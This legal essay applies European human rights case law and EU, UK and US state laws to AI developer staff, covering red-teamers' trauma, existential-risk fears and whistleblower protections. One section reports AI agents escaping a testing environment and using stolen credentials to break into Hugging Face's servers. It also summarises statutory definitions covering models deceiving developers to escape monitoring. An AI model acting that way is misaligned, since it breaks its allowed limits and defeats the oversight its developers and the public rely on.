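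A survey that included nine red-teamers is much less evidence than the research on asbestos available by 1970. But *O'Keeffe*, the Irish school case, shows that the Court does not always require knowledge of a risk in the particular setting. Trauma from repeated contact with other people's suffering is a familiar hazard, and the red-teamer could argue that his job only exposes him to it in a new way.

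The red-teamer would have to identify something the United Kingdom should have done in response. Malta's general rules on toxic materials failed largely because nobody seems to have enforced them. He would therefore need to show that British rules on health at work did not protect people like him in practice. A developer could limit the hours its staff spend on the worst material, rotate the work or supply ready-made prompts. One red-teamer told Zhang and colleagues that such prompts were reassuring because someone else had thought them up.

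Counselling is a weaker safeguard, even compared with a mask, because employees receive it after the exposure. All the participants in Zhang and colleagues' survey had access to professional support, but only five of the nine red-teamers had used it. At the company that Spence and DeMarco studied, moderators who used the wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma but not significantly less distress overall. A government could hardly rely on a counselling service without checking whether it worked. Still, the Court would probably allow governments more freedom here than it allowed Malta, because the illness is rarely fatal and experts are less sure how to prevent it.

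His best complaint may be that nobody warned him. Several people in Zhang and colleagues' study said the work was harder than they had expected, and many wanted better warnings about the material and its effects. *Vilnes* would help him most if a British regulator knew of the danger and did not disclose it. If no regulator had investigated, he could cite the Court's criticism of Malta for never studying asbestos at the yard, but only if the authorities already had reason to suspect a serious danger.

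He would normally have to sue his employer in England first. The Maltese workers did not have to do this, partly because the ordinary courts in Malta compensated only financial loss. English courts can award damages for psychiatric illness, including the suffering it causes, so he would have little basis in *Brincat* for going straight to the Strasbourg court. If he won in England, he might have nothing left to claim from the state.

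### A healthy colleague who fears the models

A colleague in the same office trains the models. She is healthy and has not had to work with disturbing material. She complains only that what the company builds may one day kill her, and that the United Kingdom is doing too little about it.

Her fear is no longer unusual. Katanich (2026), in *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’*, reported that in September 2026 Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, warned that advanced AI could pose an existential risk and called for urgent global safeguards, independent checks and agreed limits. His warning makes her complaint serious, but it does not show that the complaint is about her workplace.

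Malta's argument that everyone breathes in some asbestos was weak against men who had broken up insulation for a living. A similar argument would be strong against an employee of an AI developer, because her job does not make her more likely to die in an AI catastrophe than people in other jobs. Resigning would not reduce her risk, whereas Mr Attard's exposure ended when he left the yard in 1974.

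A claim can succeed even when many people share the danger. The residents who won in *Cannavacciuolo* shared theirs with a whole region, but they could point to real pollution around their homes. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Swiss climate case, the Grand Chamber rejected the four individual women's complaints because they had not shown that they were exposed intensely enough or had a pressing need for individual protection. Their association succeeded, but under an exception confined to climate cases, which an association of worried AI researchers probably could not use.

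A danger can be a good reason for public policy but a poor basis for an individual's claim. If AI had a one in a million chance of killing everyone in a country of 70 million people, about the population of the United Kingdom, within a year, the expected number of deaths that year would be 70. That could justify a large effort at prevention, even though each person's own risk would be only one in a million. If the chance were one in a hundred, each person's risk would be grave too.

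These numbers are only illustrations, and people disagree about the true value of *p*. Doll could count deaths among asbestos workers, but a judge here would have to choose between experts whose estimates differ enormously, with no past human extinctions to check them against.

Under Article 2 she would have to show a real and imminent risk to her own life. The Court's guide lists cases in which the Court has considered complaints from unharmed people. In one, Hungary had excluded the applicants from a witness protection programme. In another, an attacker had threatened to kill a man while trying to break down his door with an axe. These people faced threats aimed at them in particular.

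A closer comparison is *Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997), which concerned neighbours of a nuclear power station who wanted a court to review the extension of its licence. An accident there, like an AI catastrophe, was a remote possibility with terrible consequences. Although they lived closer to the power station than most people, the neighbours lost because they had not shown that they faced a specific, grave and imminent danger.

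Druzin and colleagues recognise that the requirement of a "real and immediate risk" is an obstacle. They think it suits police cases about a threat to a particular person, and argue for a broader duty to deal with grave dangers to society. They cite the Human Rights Committee, which monitors a separate United Nations treaty and requires states to act on "reasonably foreseeable" threats to life. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, the Committee considered the danger that rising seas would pose to islanders in ten to fifteen years.

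This supports the idea that a threat need not be immediate, but it helps her only a little. The Committee does not interpret the European Convention, and in the islanders' case it found no breach of the right to life, although it found breaches of other rights. It has endorsed a precautionary approach for environmental harm, not for AI.

The authors base their broader argument on the precautionary principle, which says that states should not postpone action against serious or irreversible harm just because the science is not fully certain. They accept that there is no consensus on the probability of an AI catastrophe but say it is generally agreed to be above zero. That threshold is very low, since the chance that an asteroid will destroy London is also above zero. A court would need some way to decide which remote dangers create a legal duty.

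One of their examples shows the difference between allowing a state to act and requiring it to. In 2001, in a dispute about restrictions on asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeals body held that a government may base health policy on the views of a respected minority of scientists. By the same reasoning, the United Kingdom could probably defend strict AI rules even if most experts thought them unnecessary, but the colleague needs to show that it must adopt them.

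Druzin and colleagues quote a serious objection to regulation from the legal scholar John McGinnis. He argues that regulation would delay the benefits of AI, which are certain, while there is no consensus that the existential danger is real. This objection is weaker against measures that would cause little delay, such as independent testing of the most capable models, than against a ban.

*Cannavacciuolo* helps the colleague somewhat on uncertainty, but the pollution in that case was known to exist, and the doubt was about what it had done to each resident. In her case, it is uncertain whether the models could cause a catastrophe at all. She could more plausibly argue that the state must investigate. According to the Court's guide, assessing a risk is an integral part of the duty to prevent it, at least in cases about violence by other people. A government that had never examined the danger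 would be in a much worse position than one that had studied it and chosen modest rules.

Even then, she would have to name a reasonable measure that the state had failed to take. The dockyard workers could point to dust control, but researchers disagree about what would make advanced AI safe. Governments that aim to lead in new technology may have a little less freedom than others. *The European Convention on Human Rights and The European Social Charter*, published by the Council of Europe, cites a 2008 judgment about police DNA records, in which the Court said that a state "claiming a pioneer role" in new technologies has a special responsibility to balance their benefits against people's rights. But that case concerned the state's own use of the technology.

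The government could add that she helps to create the danger. The Court has repeatedly said that Article 2 does not guarantee absolute security, particularly to people who are partly responsible for exposing themselves to unjustified danger. That argument would be unfair to a junior employee with no say over what the company builds, and it would not apply to the baker, but it does show that her position has little in common with that of the dockyard workers.

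Her claim would almost certainly fail at present. That would change if an AI system had already killed people. In *Kotilainen and Others v. Finland* (2020), a student had killed people at a school. The Court held that the state had a duty to apply effective safeguards because firearms carry a high inherent risk to life, and it criticised the police for not taking the student's gun away beforehand. The relatives did not have to show that the victims had been in particular danger before the attack. After a fatal disaster caused by AI, bereaved families could rely on *Öneryıldız* and *Kotilainen* without persuading a judge that the danger was real.

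### Whether Mr Dyer's success helps

Mr Dyer won under Article 8 without being ill. His proven exposure to asbestos had put him at greater risk than other people, even though nobody could tell whether he would fall ill. His case shows only that the colleague's good health would not in itself prevent a claim under Article 8.

She has no comparable exposure to prove, because working near a model does not leave anything in her body that might harm her later. To treat her like Mr Dyer, the Court would have to accept that a person can complain about a danger without having been exposed to it more than anyone else, and nothing in *Brincat* suggests that it would.

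A much closer match for Mr Dyer would be another red-teamer who did the same work as the man with PTSD but has stayed well. He could prove his exposure and point to a colleague who had become ill from it. But his claim would be weaker than Mr Dyer's. PTSD usually begins within months of the trauma, though it can appear later, whereas mesothelioma may take forty years to develop. A red-teamer who was still healthy after a few years would therefore have less reason to fear becoming ill. The evidence that the work is harmful is also much weaker than it was for asbestos. If he won, the 1,000 euros Mr Dyer received would be a reasonable guide to the award.

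The healthy colleague might do better to ask the government what it knows about the dangers of her employer's models than to ask for protection. The factory's neighbours in *Guerra* succeeded under Article 8 without having to prove that they were ill. But that factory had already poisoned people, and the Court would probably not extend the neighbours' right to information to cover a risk that the entire population shares.

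### Who can use the Convention

Many people who work on AI could not bring either claim in Strasbourg. The Convention does not bind the United States, where several of the leading developers are based, or the countries where much of the outsourced work takes place. A red-teamer in San Francisco would have to rely on American law. Of the moderators whom Spence and DeMarco surveyed, 62.5 per cent were in Asia. Much of the evidence of harm therefore comes from people whom the Convention does not protect.

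Even in London, employees of a privately owned developer would have a harder claim, because the United Kingdom would be answerable only for failing to regulate or inspect the developer, as Turkey was in *Cevrioğlu*. A government body that employed its own red-teamers would be in a position much closer to Malta's.

Outsourcing creates a further problem. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024) notes that red-teamers range from specialists to international crowdworkers, and the hazards probably vary with their working arrangements. An inspector can visit a developer's office but may not know that someone is testing its models from home in Leeds. The Convention protects that person too, whatever the contract says, but they may find it harder to show what they were exposed to and what the authorities could have done about it.

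Druzin and colleagues would give people abroad more protection. They argue that a state is responsible for threats to life that begin on its territory and harm people elsewhere, citing an opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights on environmental damage. The European Court of Human Rights has been more cautious. In *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), it refused to let young people living in Portugal sue 32 other countries over their greenhouse gas emissions. Someone in Lisbon who sued the United Kingdom over the dangers of a model trained in London would probably face the same obstacle.

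## How current law protects and informs employees of AI developers

AI developers in the European Union and the United Kingdom owe their staff the same general safety duties as other employers. These duties come mainly from the 1989 Framework Directive (89/391/EEC) in the EU and the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 in the UK. Neither law mentions AI, red-teaming or disturbing material, just as Malta's 1987 rules did not mention asbestos.

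### General workplace safety law

The directive requires much more of employers than Malta's rules did. Employers must assess the risks of the work, remove those they can and tackle the rest at source. They must also tell workers about the risks, train them and consult them. The duty to assess makes up for some of the vagueness, because an employer has to look for hazards that no law lists.

British law similarly requires employers to protect their employees' health so far as is "reasonably practicable". Courts have read this as requiring a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The 1974 Act counts damage to a person's mental condition as an injury. Regulations from 1999 require any employer with five or more employees to record the main findings of its risk assessment and to tell staff about the risks. A red-teamer could therefore ask what the company had written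 about his job. If the assessment covered office furniture and fire safety but not the material he reads all day, it would be good evidence against the company.

However, an employer who does not recognise a hazard will not assess it. A 1990 European directive on screen work requires employers to check workstations for risks to eyesight, physical problems and mental stress, but it does not mention the content workers view. A company could follow the directive conscientiously without tracking how many hours its employees spend reading descriptions of torture.

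British reporting rules have a similar gap. Employers must tell the authorities about certain diseases caused by work, including cancers, but not about any mental illness. The Health and Safety Executive might therefore never learn that several red-teamers at one company had post-traumatic stress disorder, unless one of them complained.

In *Brincat*, the judges asked whether anyone had applied Malta's general rules at the yard. The United Kingdom would have a better answer than Malta, since its inspectors can order improvements or stop dangerous work, and an employer who breaks the 1974 Act commits a crime. But it would still have to show what inspectors had done about this kind of work, such as visiting workplaces or publishing guidance.

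The Act also partly meets the standard set in *Vilnes*, which Norway lost because its regulators had withheld their concerns from the divers at risk. Under section 28, British inspectors must give employees factual information about their workplace when employees need it to stay adequately informed about their health and safety.

Section 3 of the Act also protects people outside the company. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum in London over bacteria in its cooling system. The prosecution did not have to prove that anyone outside had breathed in the bacteria, because a possibility of danger was enough. Prosecutors could similarly argue that a developer who tests a dangerous model carelessly exposes the public to a risk, though this would be a novel use of the Act. Courts disregard fanciful risks, so the argument would work better for a known fault in a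 particular model than for a general fear of extinction.

### Why the state needs to hear from employees

The Maltese government could have learned about the dangers of asbestos from medical journals and warned the shipyard. An official who read every journal on AI would still miss much of the evidence about the newest models, because the companies developing them have it first. Developers know how an unreleased model behaved in tests, what went wrong when staff used it and how many red-teamers have asked to change jobs.

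A government can get this information by requiring companies to report it or by protecting employees who do. Company reports are more systematic, but the company decides what to put in them. Employees who dare to speak up can correct a report that leaves something out.

In a Convention state, such a warning also has a legal effect. The Court had to infer what Malta ought to have known in 1970 from publications and a medical officer's job description. A dated report from an employee to a regulator would make a government's knowledge much easier to establish. Once officials have a credible warning, their government can no longer claim it didn't know of the risk, and a court can measure how long the government took to act.

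### What companies must report

Three American states have passed laws on the largest AI models. Unlike the 1974 Act, these laws specify the hazard they address. For Convention states, they are only examples of what a government might do.

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) all apply to "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. SB 53 requires these companies to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, while the RAISE Act and SB 315 require a report within 72 hours. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws require a report within 24 hours.

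A critical safety incident can be a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, or harm from what the laws call a catastrophic risk. It can also be a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the catastrophic risk. The term would not cover a red-teamer's mental breakdown.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable danger that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack unsupervised, or escaping control. Asbestos at Malta Drydocks would not have met this definition even without the references to AI, because the harm built up over decades of ordinary work.

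Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. They send their assessments of the dangers of using models inside the company to the state in confidence, and the employees who work with those models have no right under these laws to see the assessments. If California were a party to the Convention, this arrangement would be open to the same criticism as Norway's handling of the decompression tables.

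In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. These duties, too, concern harm that models may do to the public. The health of the people who test the models falls under general safety law instead.

### The 2024 "right to warn" letter

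In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI developers published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and six signed anonymously. They wrote that the companies knew a great deal about the risks of their systems but had only weak obligations to tell governments and none to tell the public.

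The signatories also complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking. A few weeks earlier, journalists had revealed that OpenAI could take back shares that departing employees had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI then abandoned the practice.

The main legal argument of the 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" was that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, whereas many of the dangers the signatories feared were not yet illegal. The letter asked developers to set up anonymous channels to boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish employees who went public after other channels had failed.

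*How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) presents SB 53 as a response to concerns from staff at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. California enacted the law less than sixteen months after the letter, much faster than Malta dealt with asbestos.

### Who the whistleblower laws protect

| Law | Who it protects | Which reports | To whom | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
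| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act | Employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer, the authorities and sometimes the public | 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risks and breaches of the law's transparency rules | The attorney general, federal authorities, managers and colleagues with power to investigate | 1 January 2026 |
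| Illinois SB 315 | The same group of employees | Catastrophic risks and breaches of the Act | The same recipients, plus the state's emergency agency | 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | None | Nobody | 1 January 2027 |

All three states also have general whistleblower laws, which change the picture considerably.

### The European directive

Article 87 of the AI Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*) applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to anyone who reports a breach of the Act. In their guide to the directive for people who work on AI, Koivula and Koch explain that it covers contractors and former workers as well as employees, which matters because the industry outsources much of its testing. An employee can report to the authorities without telling her employer first. She may go public if the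 authorities fail to act, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public.

The law as written gives strong protection. An employer that punishes someone who has made a report must prove that it had another justification, and no contract can take these rights away. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people can report to the AI Office online, and the office aims to confirm receipt within seven working days and give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* adds that the office can ask an anonymous informant further questions through the same system.

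But the directive does little about dangers that the AI Act permits. Legislators have postponed most duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into certain products, 2 August 2028, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Until those duties apply, someone who reports a fault they cover may not be reporting a breach. The AI Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market. A developer could argue that this exemption covers a dangerous experiment, but that argument is harder to make about a company's continuing duty to manage serious risks.

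The directive also does not cover workers' own health and safety. It applies only to the areas of EU law it lists, and health and safety at work is not among them, though the directive requires the Commission to consider adding it. A red-teamer in Paris who reported that colleagues were becoming ill would have to rely on French law and on the Framework Directive, which entitles workers to complain to the safety authority if their employer's precautions are inadequate.

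The British red-teamer would be better placed to make that complaint. The EU directive does not apply in the United Kingdom, but the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger and that reporting it is in the public interest. They can tell their employer or a regulator such as the Health and Safety Executive, but can go to the press only under stricter conditions. The Act voids any contract term that would prevent such a report. It also covers reports of dangers that break no law, which the 2024 letter had called for.

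### California, Illinois and New York

SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing covered employees for reporting and from making them sign contracts that prevent it. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, update them monthly on their reports, and share the reports every quarter with directors, except any director accused in them. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law with requiring employers to post notices of these rights at work.

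California also makes it easier for employees to win in court. An employee has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The developer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing without the report. A judge deciding whether to block a punishment temporarily must consider whether it would discourage other employees from speaking up.

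Only a small group of workers has these rights. A safety researcher who tests whether a model can help build a weapon is probably covered, but an engineer who trains the same model may not be, even if she sees the same results. Legislators removed contractors from the bill before it passed, according to an analysis from the California Legislature, so the law leaves out many professional red-teamers.

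Employees outside the group that SB 53 protects can use California's general whistleblower law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that this law covers workers in every industry who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. It may not protect employees who report a danger that is lawful.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says Illinois goes further than California by requiring an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates. California's law already has this requirement, in almost the same words. The Illinois Act is weaker in one respect, because it lacks California's rules on proof and does not let employees sue under the Act itself. A dismissed employee would have to rely on Illinois's general Whistleblower Act.

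That general Act is broader than anything in SB 53. It protects every employee who reports a substantial and specific danger "to employees, public health, or safety" to a supervisor or a government agency. A red-teamer who reported that the work was making colleagues ill could use it. A new clause also protects employees who disclose any breach of the AI law. It does not specify who must receive the disclosure, so courts might read it as covering disclosures to an outside safety organisation or even a newspaper.

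The Illinois drafters meant to exempt employees' reports from freedom-of-information requests, but the exemption mistakenly cites section 30 of the Act, which has nothing to do with whistleblowers, instead of section 20. A court would probably correct the mistake, but an employee deciding whether to report a powerful company might not want to rely on that.

New York's RAISE Act originally protected whistleblowers, but legislators later removed that protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The state's general labour law still protects employees, former employees and many contractors who report a danger to public health or safety or a breach of the law. A contractor who tests models might therefore be safer reporting a danger in New York than in California.

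### *Halet v. Luxembourg*

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, on freedom of expression, sets the minimum protection in Convention states. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of Raphaël Halet, an employee of the accountancy firm PwC who gave a journalist fourteen tax returns of multinational companies and two covering letters. PwC dismissed him, and the Luxembourg courts fined him for breaching professional secrecy. The Grand Chamber found a violation of Article 10 by twelve votes to five, reversing the result a Chamber had reached in 2021 (Voorhoof 2023, *Case Law, Strasbourg*).

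The judgment matters for AI developers because it confirms that a state may have to protect employees' speech against private employers. Under the judgment, a person's actual working relationship is also more important than their formal status, so contractors can rely on Article 10 if they depend on the company for work and owe it confidentiality.

The Court weighs six factors: the channels available, the public interest, the authenticity of the information, the harm the disclosure causes, the whistleblower's good faith and the severity of the punishment. Suppose a safety tester in London finds that a new model gives useful help with biological weapons. Her managers leave this out when they report to the government, and she sends the results to a journalist.

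The Court would first ask why she had not gone to a manager or a regulator. It normally expects this, but makes exceptions if the internal channel does not work, if retaliation is likely, or if the information concerns the very essence of the employer's business. Test results for a developer's main product might well fall under the last exception. She would also have to check the results as carefully as she could, though she would not automatically lose protection if they later proved wrong. A personal grudge or a payment from a competitor would count against her.

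The Court gives most weight to reports of illegal acts, less to reports of lawful but reprehensible conduct, and least to information that merely contributes to a public debate. This partly answers the complaint in the 2024 letter, because an employee who reports a lawful danger can win, though she needs stronger facts on the other points.

The harm caused by her disclosure could decide the case. The Court considers all the damage a disclosure may cause, including damage to the public. If she published the model's instructions for making the weapon, she could hardly claim to be protecting anyone. Disclosing only that the test had failed and that her managers had concealed it would mainly harm the company's reputation.

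*Halet* is a limited precedent for the tester because the state itself punished Mr Halet when a Luxembourg court convicted him. If a private developer dismissed the tester, she would have to show that British law or the British courts had failed to protect her. The Court would probably give the United Kingdom more freedom in how it balanced the two sides, as long as its courts had considered the right factors.

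The EU directive protects employees better than the Convention on some points. A German whistleblower network told the Court that the directive lets people choose between internal and official channels and does not require them to act in good faith. The Court's own test still considers both the choice of channel and good faith. An employee in Paris who reports a breach of the AI Act may therefore have more protection under EU law.

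*Halet* helps people who already know about a danger and want to speak about it. It does not oblige a company to tell its staff about a hazard, and the men at Malta Drydocks did not know enough to have anything to disclose.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how much can depend on who receives a disclosure. The company's AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI revealed this in July and brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August. In early October it became public that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

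The Associated Press reported both accounts in a story carried by Scripps News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. The researchers believed the company had put its corporate interests before safety, and feared that its communications about their departure would discourage colleagues from speaking.

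Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

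OpenAI said in its full statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers' letter described. The company did not say what else the breach involved, explaining that it generally keeps employment matters private. It also promised to bring in outside safety assessors.

Outsiders cannot tell from this who was right. TheZvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most commentators outside the company believed the researchers, but their opinion is not evidence of what the three had shared. An employer may have good reasons not to publish the details of a disciplinary case. Withholding them from the employee, as Korbak said OpenAI had done, is harder to justify, because an employee cannot answer an accusation without knowing what it is.

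If California law applies to the three, they would probably count as covered employees under SB 53. But the law does not protect disclosures to METR, which is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI. Their better argument would be that OpenAI dismissed them for warning their managers. They would have to show that they had reasonable cause to believe there was a "specific and substantial danger" of catastrophe, and a gradual loss of the ability to monitor AI agents may be too general to qualify. If they showed this and that the warnings contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

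The same events in London would raise a different question under *Halet*. If talking to METR was part of Korbak's job, he may not have breached any confidence, and a court would not need to treat him as a whistleblower. If he went further than the company allowed, the court would have to weigh what he disclosed against the harm it caused. Either way, the court would need to know what he had said. It would also have to consider that dismissal without notice is the heaviest penalty in employment law and discourages other employees from coming forward.

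### The case for confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to keep some information secret. A detailed account of how a red-teamer got past a model's safeguards shows other people how to do it. Competitors could copy training methods, and criminals or foreign governments could use a description of a company's security. Records may also contain customers' private information. In *Halet*, Luxembourg warned that no company's clients would be safe if employees could disclose anything that might interest the public.

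Secrecy can also help safety inside a company, because people may write more frankly about mistakes if they do not expect the press to publish their words. OpenAI defended the dismissals partly on this ground, saying that its work requires a high degree of trust.

These arguments justify limiting who receives the information and in how much detail, but not withholding it from regulators. California lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, and it exempts employees' reports from public-records requests, so an employee can warn the attorney general without revealing anything to competitors. A developer's only remaining objection is that the state might fail to keep the information secret, but that risk is a reason to improve the state's security.

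Outside evaluators such as METR may understand a warning better than a state attorney general's office would, but they have no public authority, and a developer that hires them can set the terms. Legislators could approve certain evaluators, require them to keep secrets, and add them to the list of people employees may safely tell. Developers would still control what is published, and a researcher would no longer have to guess which answers to an investigator's questions might get him fired.

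Commercial secrecy is a much weaker reason for not telling red-teamers about the dangers of their own work. A company could tell every recruit how many of its testers have needed treatment for trauma, which tasks they were doing and which safeguards helped. If the team were large enough, the company could do this without identifying anyone or revealing any prompts.
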